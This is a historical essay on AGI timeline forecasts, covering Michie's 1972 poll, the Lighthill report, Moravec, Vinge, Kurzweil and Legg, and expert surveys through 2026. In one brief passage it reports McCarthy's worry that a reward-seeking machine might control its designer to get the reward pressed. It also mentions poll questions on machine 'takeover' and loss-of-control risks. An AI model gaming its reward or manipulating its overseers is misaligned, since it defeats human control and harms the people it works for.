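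The first group's forecast date passed in 1992, when no machine had anything like an adult's general ability. The second group's date was 2022, and by the end of that year chatbots could write passable essays but could not do an ordinary office job. Nearly three in five respondents were therefore too early. If the claims of September 2026 that AGI has arrived are right, the people who said fifty years were too early by only four years.

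The remaining respondents, who answered "more than fifty years", have been right so far, but theirs was the easiest answer to get right because it covers a wait of sixty years as well as one of six hundred. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, so an answer of twenty years could be a firm belief or a casual guess.

The poll also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of respondents called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". As Michie reports it, the question set no date, so someone who feared a takeover in thirty years could have given the same answer as someone who feared one in three hundred. Most respondents thought success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy.

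Michie did not record how he found the 67, how many others declined or the exact questions on the form. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves open whether he ran the poll himself, but he probably did. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found in the archives that he had given the same questionnaire, with a scale running from five to fifty years, to guests at a conference that June. The names of the 67 are still missing. They all worked in or close to machine intelligence, and people who choose such work are more likely than others to think it will succeed, so any bias in the sample is probably towards early dates.

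### What the rest of the field thought

The poll fits poorly with the common belief that the whole field once expected AGI within a few years. Only about a quarter of respondents expected it within twenty years, the interval Simon had named in 1960, and the median answer was fifty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost every later survey had a shorter median, usually thirty to forty years. She adds that the form offered only about five answers, so some who would have said thirty-five years may have rounded up to fifty.

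The poll corrects the picture for 1972, but not necessarily for 1957. Researchers had by then spent fifteen years discovering how hard the problem was, and some of the 67 may once have agreed with Simon. There is little evidence either way because, as Muehlhauser notes, most early papers in the field did not mention timing. Doubters may have had less reason to write about it.

Collections of past forecasts can easily hide what the poll shows. Grace checked one that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, had commissioned. It contained eleven other forecasts from before 1980. If the poll counts as one more, a single author has as much weight as all 63 of the respondents Grace counts (the other four perhaps skipped the question). If each person counts once, the poll supplies 63 of the 74 opinions. The collection accidentally listed the poll twice, but two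 entries still give it too little weight. Reducing the poll to a median year also conceals how much the respondents disagreed.

Counting each respondent separately is also misleading, because the 63 people had read the same papers and answered the same questionnaire, so their answers were not independent. The poll is better treated separately from the published forecasts, since it shows what researchers thought when asked, and the forecasts come only from the few who chose to make their views public.

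### McCarthy's letter

On 21 April 1972 John McCarthy wrote to Michie from Stanford University to explain what he would argue at the June conference. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but that some fundamental discoveries were still missing and most likely nobody had even identified the fundamental problems. He wrote that the time needed "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years".

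Muehlhauser's earliest source for this remark is a 1977 article, five years later than the letter. The letter makes it a little easier to believe that Minsky knew the joke in the early 1970s, as he later implied, though not that he agreed with it. McCarthy may once have been more hopeful. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded his Stanford project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. If Moravec was right, McCarthy had given up on that schedule by 1972, a year before the decade ended.

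McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years roughly matches the poll if each doubling of the waiting time, from five years to ten, ten to twenty and so on, is equally likely to contain the date. The midpoint is then fifty years, the same as the poll's median. The chance of success within twenty years is 30%, and 27% of respondents expected it by then. Within fifty years the chance is 50%, and 59% of respondents expected it by then. McCarthy gave no probabilities, so this is only one way of reading him, but on this reading his uncertainty was about as wide as the spread of his colleagues' answers.

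He was much surer of what would happen afterwards. He wrote that a machine as intelligent as a person would become far more intelligent on the next generation of computer, so people and robots would not remain equals for long. He gave no date for this tipping point. His claim assumes less than Good's version, because people could supply the faster computer and the machine would not have to design anything.

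McCarthy also saw a danger in systems that improve themselves in ways nobody understands. A machine built to get its designer to press a reward button might do so more easily by controlling the designer than by pleasing him. Even so, he thought policy could wait, because if people had an intelligent system, one of the first things to ask it would be how they should use it. This argument has the same weakness as Good's hope that the machine would explain how to control it.

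### The conference at Villa Serbelloni

McCarthy ended his letter by doubting that the conference would be useful. Powell shows from the Rockefeller Foundation's records that he attended, although a later history of AI says he refused to go. The foundation hosted ten men at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, from 11 to 15 June 1972 to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Nine came from computing or closely related industry, and the tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie had invited as a "lay assessor". The villa's director thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers as well.

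The group listed risks that are now familiar: people might lose control of systems too complex to understand, political megalomaniacs might use the machines, and countries might fall into "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". In its much milder joint conclusion, the group acknowledged important social consequences but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and it committed nobody to further work.

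Powell thinks the participants were disingenuous when they said it was too early to make policy. In her view, they were protecting their funding and trusted their own hopeful guesses about the future. This is plausible for Michie, who already knew that James Lighthill was reviewing the field for its main British funder. It fits McCarthy less well, because he thought human-level machine intelligence might take five hundred years, which was an honest reason to put policy off. But he also thought it might take only five, and in that case waiting was poor advice.

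### Lighthill's case

The Science Research Council wanted an outsider's view, so it asked Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician known for his work on fluids, who had never worked on AI. He spent two months reading and consulting. His independence is open to question. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes a council worried about costs, and cites the historian Jon Agar's finding that Lighthill had received a fairly strong steer about what to expect.

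The council printed Lighthill's survey, dated July 1972, with several replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to study the brain. He criticized the research between these two, which he called "building robots". By this he meant machines and programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, including chess programs and systems that stack toy blocks.

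Lighthill's main argument was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows far faster than the number of pieces. Ten facts form 1,023 different groups, and thirty form more than a billion. Searching through such combinations soon exceeds the capacity of any computer. Programmers had got round this by building in a great deal of human knowledge about one kind of problem, but Lighthill argued that the intelligence was then the programmers' and didn't help with the next problem. After twenty-five years, the best chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, mostly because of rules people had written for judging positions.

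The robots were doing worse. They used a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of quite different shapes, and their builders struggled to give them the coordination an octopus can learn. Lighthill admired one recent program, by Terry Winograd of MIT, that discussed a tabletop of coloured blocks in English. But he noted that it needed a large computer to keep up even a slow conversation, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to keep the method from extending to a much wider subject.

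"Able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He answered that it would be wise to compare past predictions with what had happened. Jefferson had made the same argument in 1952, but Lighthill could cite twenty-five years of attempts.

### The replies

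Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the B Lighthill used for "building robots" ought to stand for basic research. He said this research aimed to find the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and that the other two kinds of work would suffer without it. Michie compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers use to test theories of aerodynamics, and argued that nobody would describe aerodynamics as building wind tunnels. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading Americans but not asked for their opinions. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill, and Longuet-Higgins mostly agreed about the technology.

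In June 1973 Lighthill debated Michie, McCarthy and Gregory at the Royal Institution in London for BBC television. The following March, McCarthy (1974) wrote in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* that Lighthill had taken his shot at AI and missed. He said researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and much of their work aimed to reduce it. Lighthill had praised an automatic aircraft landing system built with conventional engineering, but McCarthy pointed out that it relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. He argued that a system that had to find a dirt strip by sight and avoid the cows on it would need AI.

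Despite the tone of the debate, Michie and Lighthill agreed that knowledge can replace search. A puzzle in Michie's *Nature* article shows how. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the other 62 squares must be covered with 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares. A program that tries arrangements one after another faces an enormous search. But the two missing corners are the same colour, and every domino covers one black and one white square, so the task is impossible. Lighthill concluded that people would have to supply such knowledge afresh for every problem, while Michie thought research should study how a machine could find and use it for itself.

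Lighthill's argument was stronger for the programs of 1972, but Michie's proved stronger in the long run, because machines now learn from examples much of what programmers once had to write down. Michie could not say how long the research would take, though, and a body deciding what to fund over the next few years needed to know that.

Neither man's reply vindicated the old forecasts. McCarthy conceded that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with time scales, and that they "were mistaken". He asked the next inventors to express their hopes "in a more guarded form". He also mentioned a £250 bet that chess programs would be better than experienced amateurs by 1978. He lost the bet that year, when the chess master David Levy beat the strongest program in a match.

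### What Lighthill forecast, and what the council did

Lighthill reported, with evident agreement, that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems that learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century. That was correct. He refused to speculate about later developments, which he thought too uncertain to mention. People often remember him as having declared AI impossible, but his forecast covered only the twentieth century. The chatbots of the 2020s are general in just the way he doubted, but they came too late to contradict it.

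Some of his smaller judgements were less accurate. He wrote that machine recognition of handwriting appeared "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s banks and post offices were using machines to read it. Many of these machines had learned from examples, a method he thought feasible in speech recognition only for tiny vocabularies such as the ten digits.

He also expected the field to break up within twenty-five years as each branch grew closer to the people who used its results. He was partly right. By the 1990s, specialists in vision, speech and robotics had their own conferences and often avoided the name AI. But the field survived, and the same kinds of neural network have since spread through most of its branches.

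Lighthill's forecast that research on general-purpose robots would lose prestige and then money is hard to score, because he was writing for the people who controlled the money. An introduction to the online edition of his report says the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council, lasting almost a decade. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Funding returned after 1982 through the Alvey programme, a national plan for computing research.

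The report probably deserves only part of the blame for the cuts. The council was already worried about costs, and Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues that it had steered Lighthill before he made his criticisms. American military funding for AI fell around the same time. The cuts hurt Michie's department badly, but they cannot have done much to delay human-level machines. Michie himself estimated that the United States was supporting at least twenty times as much AI research as Britain.

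## Forecasts from computer power: Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg

When money returned to AI in the early 1980s, much of it came from companies that wanted expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to one narrow kind of decision. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure customers' orders. By 1986, R1 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

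Muehlhauser finds the evidence mixed but concludes that the boom was mainly about useful products for particular tasks, not AGI. Japan's Fifth Generation project fits that reading least well, because the government announced it in 1981 as a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. At a panel in 1984, senior American researchers tried to lower expectations by reminding colleagues of past failed forecasts, and the moderator, Drew McDermott, warned of an "AI Winter" if the field didn't discipline itself. The market for expert systems collapsed a few years later, and the Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without producing the intelligent computers it was meant to build.

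The best evidence for Muehlhauser's view is how few people forecast AGI during the boom. A search for published forecasts found only three between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. The search may have missed some, but an industry that was promising AGI should have produced more than three. Both men based their forecasts on the growth of computer power, not on expert systems.

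### Moravec's calculation

As a student of John McCarthy's at Stanford in the early 1970s, Moravec found that the laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for even simple vision in real time. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, but Moravec thought it lacked speed. His view made forecasting easier, because people could measure speed and had records of how it had grown.

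Moravec's method was to estimate how many operations a second the brain performs, plot how much computing a fixed sum buys each year, and extend the line until it reaches that estimate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

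In 1998 a $1,000 computer managed roughly 100 MIPS. To match the brain by Moravec's estimate, it had to become a million times faster at the same price, which takes 20 doublings. Moravec found that computing power at a given price doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He expected suitable machines in the 2020s. The table shows the year in which a $1,000 computer would match the brain at each of these rates, and how that year changes if matching the brain takes 100 or 1,000 times as much computing as he thought.

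| Doubling time | Moravec's estimate is right | 100 times too low | 1,000 times too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 2018 | 2025 | 2028 |
| 18 months | 2028 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 24 months | 2038 | 2051 | 2058 |

If computer power doubles every 12 months, the fastest rate, an error of a factor of 1,000 in the brain estimate shifts the forecast date by only ten years. The doubling time matters more. If it is 24 months instead of 12, the date is twenty years later even if the brain estimate is right.

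Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power could well have been far off. He scaled up from the retina by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger. But he put the number of neurons at 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons would have given a figure a hundred times lower. *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that a single neuron computes much more than people generally believed, which could leave the computers of the day short by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 33 to 66 years.

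Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because brains did not evolve to play chess, and an efficiency of one part in 3,000 would have sounded just as plausible if his estimate had been a hundred times higher.

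Moravec's forecast dates had changed a good deal before 1998. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^12 operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could build a machine that powerful in about ten years. By the end of the decade his forecast was about 20 years, given as much effort as the weapons laboratories received. Nobody made either effort, so these forecasts were never tested. For his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he raised the brain estimate to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In 1998 he raised the estimate to 10^14 and lowered the computer's expected price to $1,000, but the date hardly changed because computing was getting cheaper faster than he had expected.

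Computer hardware improved roughly on Moravec's schedule. Grace (2015) found that prices in 2015 were fairly consistent with his line, at about $3 for a billion floating-point operations a second rather than the $1 or so it implied. At the conversion rate she uses, his figure for the brain is about 43 trillion of these operations a second. Graphics cards costing around $1,000 reached that speed near the end of 2022, according to their makers' figures. Moravec also expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough by about 2008, and that year the fastest one passed 10^15 operations a second. But nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Moravec had not claimed that anyone would by then. In his book *Robot*, published around the same time as the paper, he allowed until about 2040 for robots with human-level intelligence.

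### Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg

Vernor Vinge based his 1993 forecast largely on the same trend, and cited Moravec. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge did not want his own forecast to keep moving. He was less careful in the paper's abstract, where he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a deadline that passed in 2023.

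Vinge forecast superhuman intelligence, which is a higher level than AGI. His forecast would also come true if people, rather than machines, reached that level through close links to computers or through biological improvements. Vinge, who died in 2024, kept the same range of years in *The Technological Singularity* (2010).

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on machines that read text and recognise speech, estimated in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a device costing about $6,000 in 2019 money to reach that speed by 2019. The blog post *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this forecast with an Apple desktop computer that cost more than $10,000 and did 11 trillion operations a second, and finds the computer about 1,000 times too slow. A machine built around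 graphics cards would have come closer but still fallen well short.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, as he had forecast. Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the terms. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations does not settle the bet, because under the rules each judge interviews each contestant for two hours. Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, posed the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and in October 2025 its users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Kurzweil's 2005 book puts the "singularity", his term for the point at which machine intelligence transforms human life, at 2045, according to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*. He kept both dates in his 2024 book.

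Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, gave a probability distribution, which the others did not. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He still thought that year the most likely, but when he set out his beliefs more systematically, the average was 2028, and he was 90% confident of a date between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that sceptics would deny that human-level AGI had arrived when it did.

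Carl Shulman, a researcher, objected in a comment on the post that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as one who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave similar estimates, though he admitted that his sample was probably unrepresentative. Shulman's objection was a good one, and Legg's later figures were more cautious. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His earlier range implied only a 5% chance of a date after 2036, assuming equal chances on either side of the range. At the end of 2011 he nevertheless described his forecast as unchanged.

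Legg has kept to that date since. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* reports that in December 2025 he again gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and praises him for sixteen years of consistency. That praise is a little generous, because in 2009 he was forecasting "roughly human level AGI", and 2028 was his average, not the year of even odds. If "minimal AGI" is an easier standard, he has kept the year by forecasting a less capable machine.

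The dates for two of Legg's smaller forecasts have passed. He expected a supercomputer to do about 10^18 operations a second by 2020. The fastest machine that year reached a little under half that speed, and one passed 10^18 in 2022. At the end of 2011 he also expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 separate programs had learned most of these abilities, but no single well-known system combined them. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, used one network to play games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm, but it did not process sound, so the forecast had still not quite come true.

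| Forecast | What it names | Date | In December 2026 | Later revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations a second for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Came true early | Replaced in 1998 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 operations a second for $1,000 | 2020s | Came true around 2022 | "About 2030" in his 2004 account |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open | Kept in 2010 |
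| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 operations a second for about $6,000 | 2019 | Expired, wrong | None found |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open | Kept in 2024 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open | Kept in 2024 |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level AI, at even odds | By 2028 | Open | Kept in 2025, for "minimal AGI" |

The first row is based on Legg's 2009 post, which mentions a PC with two high-end graphics cards that did about 10^13 operations a second. A hobbyist could therefore reach Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain more than ten years earlier than forecast. All the forecasts that are still open depend on something besides hardware.

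### How well Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 did

Kurzweil's 1999 book also describes daily life in 2009, which gave researchers an unusually large set of expired forecasts by one person. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to judge each one as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, they recruited the volunteers on two internet forums, one devoted to futurology. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all have judged the same ones.

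The nine volunteers made 531 judgements. Of these, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", which gives Kurzweil a score of 42%. Another 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers could not decide on the rest. One volunteer made almost a third of the judgements by assessing all 172 statements, but averaging the volunteers' separate scores barely changes the result. A second group of volunteers, who were not given the statements in random order, was harsher and judged 57% false or weakly false.

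Kurzweil gave himself twice the score in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He counted 147 forecasts for 2009 and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong, which makes 86% correct or essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier count of his with a higher score, 102 out of 108.

Much of the difference comes from how he interprets his own forecasts. He had forecast that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore small music players as pins. He had also forecast that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and he counts cameras and music players as portable computers. Each reading is just about defensible. But Armstrong and colleagues had told their volunteers to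 judge whether a forecast would have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, and such a person would have expected computers sewn into jackets by 2009.

Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. They may be right, but nobody gave the volunteers a set of forecasts by an ordinary well-informed person of 1999, so there is nothing to compare the score with. They have a stronger case when they say that Kurzweil's high opinion of his own record suggests he does not learn much from his mistakes. They also reject his "law of accelerating returns" as a general law of evolution and technology, because a plague or a meteor could have changed the timing of either. They think it is much more robust as a description of computing since the Second World War.

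He did worse over a longer interval. In a later test, 34 volunteers judged 105 of his statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true and 52% false. Five statements were rated false by every volunteer who judged them, and all five were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the caller seems to be in the room. His twenty-year forecasts were thus little more than half as accurate as his ten-year ones, and his forecast for 2029 was made thirty years ahead. But recent language models have made the 2029 forecast look better than most of his statements about 2019, which is a reason to judge it on current evidence rather than on his average accuracy.

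### Whether hardware is enough

The main objection to all these forecasts, made by McCarthy, is that a fast computer does nothing intelligent without the right program. Vinge partly accepted this. He expected many false starts in developing the software, and thought self-aware machines would probably come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Legg went further in 2009, writing that computer power was probably no longer what held AGI back and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. If so, the year when computers match the brain's computing power is closer to an earliest likely date for AGI than to a forecast of when it will arrive.

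Moravec answered that more computing changes which programs people can write. With 1 MIPS, a robot could follow a white line, and carefully hand-written programs worked best. With 100 MIPS, it could follow a road, but the program had to weigh so many possibilities that a learning program set its parameters better than a programmer could. Machines that read print had changed similarly. In the late 1980s, with computers of about 10 MIPS, programmers designed detectors for the parts of each letter. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs learned unfamiliar typefaces from examples.

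His argument would also explain the stagnation that Dreyfus and Lighthill saw. Moravec says that AI researchers had computers of only about 1 MIPS until around 1990, because as computing power fell in price they got cheaper machines instead of faster ones. By his estimate, the field had spent decades testing its ideas on machines with about a hundredth of the power of a housefly's brain. The hand-written rules of the 1960s would probably have failed on any machine, as Dreyfus could reply, but faster machines made it practical to abandon them.

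Events have mostly supported Moravec. In 2012 a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards, with a method well known in the 1980s, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Language models came from the same approach with far more computing. Researchers still had to invent new methods, including the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and they needed the vast amount of text on the internet. McCarthy was therefore right to some extent that breakthroughs were necessary, but researchers found them partly because they had machines to try them on.

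Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations a second for the brain covers running a mind that has already learned, but not the computation needed to train it. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, which would take about a hundred years at 10^14 a second. Moravec partly anticipated this problem. He wrote that large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in each robot, would do the training, and that makers would then copy the result into every machine. A computer of that size could train GPT-3 in about five weeks. But GPT-3 was far from human level, and its successors have needed much more computation to train.

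He did not apply this idea to the economics of AI. In the same paper he argued, much as Bowden had against Good, that nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to make one artificial human, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. Copying undermines his argument too, because one expensive computer can produce millions of workers. AI companies now spend billions of dollars based on that reasoning, and the systems that people in 2026 call AGI run in data centres, not on $1,000 computers.

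Forecasters could therefore predict fairly well from the price of computing when learning methods would begin to work, but not how much training a human-level system would need or whether current methods would produce one. Many forecasters in the 2020s instead extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which at least measures what the systems do.

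## Surveys of experts since 2006, and forecasts that proved too slow

Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg each gave a personal forecast, and people who write at length about thinking machines tend to expect them soon. To find out what others in the field believed, researchers sent out questionnaires, as Michie had in his 1972 poll.

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years since the workshop that named the field. The audience, which included every surviving participant of the 1956 workshop, voted on how soon machines would simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who voted, 41% said more than fifty years, another 41% said never, and six people wrongly said within ten years (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

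Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave even odds of a machine passing a Turing test by 2040 and doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Some of the contrast with the earlier survey comes from its wording, since "every other aspect" of human intelligence might include feelings. The choice of respondents probably also contributed, since people who attend a conference on AGI usually already think it is worth working on.

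### The main surveys

In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom, both at Oxford, emailed 549 people and received 170 replies. They asked about a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They called such a machine high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but later surveys set a much higher standard for that term. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by 2040.

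That date depends heavily on the 72 respondents who had attended conferences on AGI, whose median was 2040. The medians of the other three groups, which included the most-cited authors in AI, fell between 2048 and 2050. The average answer was much later, 2081, because some respondents named years centuries away and nobody could name a year before 2012.

Müller and Bostrom also asked how likely it was that, soon after such a machine existed, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, a scenario close to Good's intelligence explosion. The median answer was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The AGI conference-goers gave 90% within thirty years and the most-cited authors 50%. Even the conference-goers were less certain than Good, who had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

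Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led four larger surveys of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The figures given here for that survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

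The most recent large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly questions an invited panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. The survey defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

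| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Event | Median year for even odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Machines do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | HLMI | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | HLMI | 2059 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | HLMI | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | HLMI | 2042 |
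| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Invited panel | Not published with the results | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

Between the first and last AI Impacts surveys, eight years passed and the date for HLMI came nineteen years closer, so the forecast interval fell from 45 years to 18. Good's dates had moved in the opposite direction. Most of the change came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. (The 2023 paper puts the 2022 median at 2060, a year later than Portfolio does.)

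Forecasters who keep revising in one direction have probably been slow to take in the evidence, because anyone who expects to move a date earlier next year should move it now. But the median forecasts shifted by a large amount only twice, and the same burst of progress in language models may have caused both shifts. These two shifts do not justify assuming that the median in the next survey will be even earlier.

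The 2026 panel's standard was easier to meet than HLMI because it left out physical work and allowed the machine to cost more than people. Yet the panel's median year is eight years later than that of the AI Impacts survey sixteen months earlier. The panel includes people who build AI, but also economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress.

Even the 2050 date overstates the panel's confidence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the median year if it does. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, halfway between the panel's conditional figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which gives a date of about 2057. This is only approximate because it treats the median answers to separate questions as if one person had given them all.

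### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts asks some respondents when HLMI will arrive and others when all occupations will be fully automatable. The second group has given much later dates in every survey. In 2024 its median was 2098, 56 years after the median for HLMI. The gap was 69 years in 2023, about 105 in 2022 and 77 in 2016.

These answers are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Full automation should therefore be possible no later than HLMI. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so the difference is not due to one group being more sceptical. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though definitions and phrasing may contribute. People may picture the hardest occupations to automate when asked about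 occupations, but no particular task when asked about "every task".

Anyone who quotes the latest survey as predicting human-level machines by 2042 is therefore choosing the earlier of two answers. The gap between the two answers has narrowed, but it is still longer than the experts' expected wait for HLMI.

The form of the question has a smaller effect. AI Impacts asks some people how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50% (fixed probabilities) and others for the chance within a set number of years (fixed years). In 2016 the median answer to the first question was forty years, but people asked for the chance within forty years gave a median of 30%. People can express doubt in the second question by giving a low probability, whereas they have to name some date in the first.

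The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's pairs and merge the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 10%. Their average is 47% and their median is 40%, so the group reaches even odds sooner if the analyst uses averages.

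The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question is also complicated because it asks when most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it counts, should answer 2045. In an earlier wave, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that AI most closely matched a particular scenario. The average answer for one scenario was 23%. The institute at first reported such answers as the probability of the scenario, but later corrected its report. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake.

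### Who answers

Because the response rate was low, the results could be misleading if the people who ignored the survey held different views from those who answered it, and Müller and Bostrom had reason to worry that they did. Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at one of the conferences whose participants they surveyed, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check for bias, they pressed 28 other people who had not replied, and three then answered. One named a much later year than the median for his or her group and the other two named earlier years, but three answers are too few to show whether the results were biased.

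AI Impacts did more to limit selection bias. Grace says in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that AI Impacts paid people to respond and sent them many reminders. Of those who began the survey, 95% finished it. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as the average to reply, and those who did expected HLMI earlier, so their underrepresentation makes the median slightly too late. In 2016, the forecast was 30 years for researchers from Asia and 74 for those from North America.

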